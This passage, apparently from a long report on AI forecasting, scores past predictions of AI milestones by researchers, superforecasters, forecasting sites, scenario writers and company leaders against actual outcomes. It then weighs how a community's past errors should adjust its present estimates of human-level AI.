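| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives an average squared error of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% to everything.

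These results are better evidence of a bias toward pessimism than the Putnam error is, because forecasts for 2025 could have been wrong in either direction, and both groups were too pessimistic on all four questions. However, the questions overlap heavily, since all four results depended on improvements in language models.

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

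Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The experts' advantage on AI may also be weak evidence about AI specialists in general, because few took part. Hadshar reports that five to nine of them answered the longer-range AI questions.

### LEAP and the Millennium Prize

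The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the first results.

One of its first questions was when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, figures that Bazir, in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, also reports. On a straight line between those points, the chance reaches 50% in about 2037:

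2030 + 10 × (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 2037.5

The forecast was about 11 years too late, even though the experts made it only about a year before the event and the question counted mere assistance. They gave a 60% chance by 2040 but only a 20% chance before 2030, so they considered anything like the proofs of 2026 unlikely to come that early.

Amateur and semi-professional forecasters did no better at predicting when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers compete to predict events, was December 2059, 33 years too late. The site's forecast for the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved was September 2031, five years too late. Only 21 people had answered the first question and 61 the second.

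LEAP's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon were closer. According to the figure METR published in May 2026, the horizon had already risen by 84% of the amount the experts expected by the end of the year. It had passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours but not the superforecasters' 3.5 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. Experts answered 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. All three dates were too late if Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for September's best model is right, but METR has not measured this, so the question is still open. Superforecasters, who had previously been more cautious than the experts, gave earlier dates than them for both this milestone and AGI.

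### Forecasts that ran early

*AI 2027* is the best-documented forecast that erred in the other direction, because its writers included numbers that they could check later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measured quantities were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the group put the pace at 70–90%. At that rate, events would be two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after publication.

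The rise from 65% is not good evidence that progress was catching up with the predictions, because in August the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The figure also depends on the method of averaging. In February, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because nearly half of them concerned computing power, the group preferred to average within each category first, which gave 65%.

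Individual predictions missed in both directions:

- **Software engineering.** The scenario had AI fixing 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, by mid-2025. The best score then was 74.5%, and it was still only 80.9% at the end of the year, so the prediction was at least six months too early.
- **Valuation.** It had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, four months later.
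- **Revenue.** It had the leading company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion, so this prediction was slightly too late.
- **Time horizon.** Progress matched the trajectory that the forecasters had intended, but was only 66% as fast as the one in their published graph, which contained an error.

The scenario's largest claims concern 2027 and are still unresolved, as are those of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. The wrong prediction, that freely downloadable models would fade, was about who would have advanced AI rather than when it would arrive.

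Company leaders have made much larger errors. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Human drivers still provide most of them, so his forecast was at least five years too early. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in 2025, and its fleet is still far short of a million, so his forecast was at least six years too early.

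The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years have now passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this was true inside Anthropic but not yet across the software industry.

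These quotations are well known partly because the predictions in them failed. Zimmer and Musk also had a product to promote. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious about driving, giving even odds that AI could replace truck drivers by 2027. That date has not passed, and later respondents gave a later one.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids selective memory by grading every prediction it makes. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But grading a list of events expected within twelve months mainly reveals forecasts that were too early, because events that happened without being listed don't count as misses.

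### The errors by community

| Community | Too late | Too early |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers | Putnam, +25 years; Millennium Prize problem, +24; Python code and essays, +3 | *Angry Birds*, −4 or worse; laundry and *StarCraft II*, −1 or worse |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025, given a 2.3% chance | None of the four AI questions |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025, given an 8.6% chance | None of the four AI questions |
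| LEAP experts | Help with a Millennium Prize problem, about +11 | None so far |
| Metaculus forecasters | Riemann hypothesis, +33; next Millennium Prize problem, +5 | Neither of these two questions |
| Research institutes | Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year instead of 200% | No dated milestone yet |
| Scenario writers (*AI 2027*) | Revenue, slightly | Overall pace, −0.1 to −0.4 |
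| Company leaders and prominent scientists | None of the quotations above | Robotaxis, −6 or worse; Lyft rides and radiology, −5 or worse |
| Futurists | Little | About half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false |

Economists are missing because their recent forecasts of AI's effect on growth are not due yet.

Every forecast in the "too late" column that missed by more than ten years was about mathematics. The main cause of all these errors is probably that companies learned to train models to reason at length about problems with checkable answers. Excluding mathematics, the surveyed researchers' errors range from about −4 to +5 years, with several in each direction. Forecasts about mathematics have therefore gone from typically too early to typically too late, with a milder shift for language and code. Forecasts about robots and self-driving cars are still typically too early.

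### Benchmarks and economic effects

Many people think forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models have become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 forecasters, most of whom expected human-level AI soon. Their answers test both halves of this claim on the same people.

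| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
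| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were roughly right about most benchmarks, but revenue reached $30.4 billion, almost twice the $16 billion they expected. This was partly because they started from an old figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, it passed $16 billion around the end of July 2025, so the forecast was about five months too late.

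The revenue forecasts, which concern an economic effect, erred in the same direction as the larger benchmark errors. *AI 2027* reversed the usual pattern by predicting progress on the software benchmark too early and revenue slightly too late. So forecasts of benchmarks and of economic effects do not reliably err in opposite directions.

A better dividing line is whether a system can do its work entirely on a computer. A company can sell a better language model to millions of customers the day it is released. A self-driving car has to handle rare dangers, satisfy regulators and replace expensive equipment, and a program that reads scans replaces only part of a radiologist's job. Forecasts that ignored these obstacles were too early, and so was the forecast that the public would soon rank technology among the country's worst problems.

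The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of forecast came largely from different people. Most of the dates that proved too early for self-driving cars came from company leaders, while most of those that proved too late for mathematics came from surveys and forecasting tournaments. In addition, revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which can rise long before their output does.

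## Whether a community's past errors should shift its present estimates

If a group's predicted dates have usually been too late, readers can try to improve its next prediction by moving it earlier. Such adjustments matter most when groups disagree, and the newest estimates of human-level AI range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

### The newest estimates

| Who, and when they answered | What they were dating | Estimate |
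|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | AGI, without a definition | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, August 2025 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 2030–2035, possibly the early end |
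| Metaculus forecasters, early 2026 | AGI under the site's own rules | About 2033 |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, by a strict definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The figures for Amodei and Metaculus come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026. The dates differ partly because they are for different targets. A forecasting site needs checkable rules, and RAND points out that this narrows the target and usually makes it easier to reach. But people in the same organization with the same data also disagree widely. Opinion can also change quickly. As recently as 2020, Metaculus forecasters put AGI in about 2070.

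The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057.

### Asking a panel to predict itself

LEAP is a promising source of corrections because it surveys the same people repeatedly. At its launch in 2025, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also includes superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists explain their answers, and the surveys are due to run through 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out which panelists have been most accurate and what they believe about other subjects.

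In some LEAP questions, panelists predict what the panel will think. For an early one, they read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each in 2030 as the best match for events. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Two outside critics objected that these are different quantities. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that description if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The panelist's best answer is then

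0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

This is more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so we can't tell what the panel believed.

The institute corrected its report but defended the design, because people in 2030 may disagree about which description came true and a vote gives it something definite to score. The institute also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one member. The critics agreed that scoring is useful but wanted the institute to ask for people's own views as well, which would take only one more question.

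The AGI question is less confusing because it asks for a probability and a year. But it asks when the panel will agree that a system qualifies, which could be years after one first does. The experts may therefore expect the technology itself before 2050.

### The case for correcting a date, with an example

Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more than once. LEAP's experts expected too little progress on hard programming problems, as the 2022 tournament's forecasters had on other benchmarks. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

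Groups also seem slow to correct themselves. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered another edition of the survey by Grace's team. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with 2050 the year before. But a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis 23 months after the survey. LEAP's experts have moved a little, raising their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

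Subtracting a group's average past error from its next date can mislead, because one task can dominate the average. The surveyed researchers' 2016 forecasts for nine tasks that AI has since done, or whose dates have passed, were about 3.7 years too late on average. The forecast for the Putnam mathematics contest was 25 years too late, while the other eight were only about a year late on average. Errors also tend to be larger for distant dates, but subtracting 25 years from the researchers' 2047 date for HLMI gives 2022, the year before they answered.

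Comparing waiting times avoids this problem. The researchers expected the Putnam to take 34 years and it took nine, a ratio of 0.26. For three of the nine tasks the ratio was above 1, because the date passed first. The middle ratio is 0.75. In 2023 the researchers put HLMI 24 years away, so the corrected date is

2023 + 0.75 × 24 = 2041

This moves the date six years earlier, which is too much for such a thin record. Nine results are few, and several of them came from the same advances in language models. If results have an average correlation of r, then n of them are worth about

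n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, nine results are worth 9 / 5 = 1.8.

The share of the six-year shift that someone should keep also depends on how firmly they believed beforehand that the group was not biased toward early or late dates. If that belief carries as much weight as four independent results, they should keep 1.8 / (1.8 + 4) = 31% of the shift, which gives a corrected date of 2045. If the nine results had been independent, the share would be 9 / (9 + 4) = 69% and the corrected date would be 2043.

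The correlation of 0.5 and the weight of four are guesses, but every choice of values gives a date between 2041 and 2047. That range is far narrower than the 17-year difference between researchers' answers when asked for years and when asked for probabilities.

Forecasters make similar corrections in practice. In August 2026 Kokotajlo judged events to be moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, which put the automated coder in mid-2027, while a speed of 60% would have put it in early 2028. Todd found that developments company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, so the waits they predict should be multiplied by one to three. Amodei's forecast of one to two years then becomes one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032. Even after both corrections, his range ends more than a decade before the surveyed researchers' date.

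### Why an old record may mislead

Correcting a forecast for a community's past errors can make it worse. In 2016, the best-known errors in the field were those of its founders. Simon and Newell had expected a computer to become chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. Researchers in 2016 estimated that AI would match the best students on the Putnam in 34 years. A reader who multiplied that estimate by four to correct for the founders' error would have expected AI to reach that level in 2152, but it did so in 2025.

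The founders and the researchers of 2016 were different people, with different evidence and different targets. Simon and Newell judged from a handful of small programs, whereas today's forecasters have years of measurements. But measurements have not prevented large errors. LEAP's experts could look up the current scores and still underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project built its August model on measured trends, and the speed-up in November still surprised the group.

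Forecasters may also have already learned from their mistakes. Todd, who sits on LEAP's panel, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he erred because he expected progress to slow partway back to its pace before 2024, and because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He says he had fixed both problems by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. Moving his dates earlier now because of the old misses would correct for the same errors twice.

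Some of the misses are also less informative than they look. The programming score that LEAP's experts mispredicted came from 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

The most serious difficulty for LEAP's date is that its definition of AGI requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the slowest occupation sets the date. Suppose AI is forecast to become good enough at five occupations in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2038 and 2050. If the first four forecasts are each five years too late, the date for AGI is still 2050. Past underestimates of progress in mathematics and programming are therefore weak evidence that LEAP's date is too late, since that date may depend on other occupations.

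Little evidence shows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the early questions, but they still disagreed widely about the long-term risks of AI after months of discussion. At least one group must therefore be badly wrong about those risks despite its short-range record. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI systems that make forecasts. They now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers still have to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds.

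For these reasons, it makes more sense to correct forecasts by type of task than by community. LEAP's next mathematics forecast should probably move much earlier, and its 2050 date only slightly earlier.

### What forecasters gain from their dates

People also discount forecasts when the forecaster stands to gain from them. AI companies raise money more easily if investors expect results soon. RAND notes that the firms investing the most often make the boldest predictions, so their spending can't count as separate confirmation. Still, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend over $300 billion in 2025, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom received about $500 million over a decade. But a company may spend because it fears that a rival will reach human-level AI first, whatever arrival date it expects.

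LEAP's first results show little sign that industry experts expect faster progress than academics, as they would if working for an AI company pulled people toward early dates. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Karger and colleagues also found that AI company employees expected the same economic growth as academic economists. But only 20 of LEAP's original panelists worked for the five leading AI companies, so a moderate bias among them would be hard to detect.

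Company leaders give much earlier dates than the panel. They may be promoting their companies to investors and recruits, or they may have seen unreleased models. Their forecasts were only slightly too early in Todd's scoring, which suggests that promotion is not the whole explanation.

Advocates have motives too. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, and a near date makes a pause more urgent. Early dates suit both the companies and the people who want to stop them. Forecasters can also face pressure to give late dates. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype. But several of his predictions for 2026 proved too cautious.

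None of this evidence shows how many years a motive adds to or removes from a forecast. It is a reason to check a forecaster's argument and record more carefully, but not to subtract a fixed number of years from the date.

### Agreement between groups that share their evidence

Surveys, forecasting sites and models of computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. RAND treats this agreement as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent, but the people and data overlap a good deal. Staff from RAND and Epoch AI sit on LEAP's panel. LEAP asks about METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project also uses. RAND thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on its report, and three language models wrote most of the first draft. RAND also cites a European assessment that it describes as independent, but RAND published that assessment, which reviewed the same evidence.

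METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues moved their dates in November. Nine days after their post, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, again because AI is speeding up research. A reader who treats the forecast and the article as separate evidence may be counting one company's data twice.

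The formula for related results also applies to groups. If five communities agree and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their agreement counts as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent opinions. The real correlation is unknown, but it could well rise. Alexander reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. If forecasters in different communities start consulting the same few models, their errors will become more correlated even if they never read each other's work.

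LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project both follow METR's measurements, but their forecasts are more than twenty years apart. Different definitions explain part of the gap, and disagreements about how AI will develop explain the rest.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

People who expect human-level AI soon think that skill on measured tasks will carry over to whole jobs. Doubters think the tests leave out what makes jobs hard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and can't plan. (Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer, which is earlier than LEAP's date.)

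The best test is to give AI the same real jobs every few months and have employers grade the results, as Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index have begun to do. RAND suggests that planners reconsider late arrival dates if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If time horizons reach several weeks and clients still reject most of AI's freelance work, those who doubted the tests will have been right.

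The camps also disagree about whether AI research will keep speeding itself up. RAND counts AI substantially automating more than half of AI research as another reason to reconsider late dates. That share could be misleading, because the remaining tasks might still limit overall progress. A better sign would be progress that keeps accelerating at several companies without a matching increase in computing power. If AI takes over most research tasks in 2027 but progress stays at about twice its old pace, the early dates will look much less likely. Outsiders may not find out quickly, because companies worry that publishing such figures would help competitors or invite regulation.

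A third disagreement is about how fast firms will adopt AI, which affects forecasts of transformative AI more than forecasts of what AI can do. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. RAND points out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

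Adoption is the easiest of these to track. LEAP's median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On a similar measure, Todd puts the share at 5.7% by the end of 2025. If the share keeps growing at that rate, it will pass 18% in 2029.

AI use can rise long before jobs disappear, so employment is a separate test. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with the 6.8% that past trends implied. Official statistics will show by 2030 which forecast was closer.
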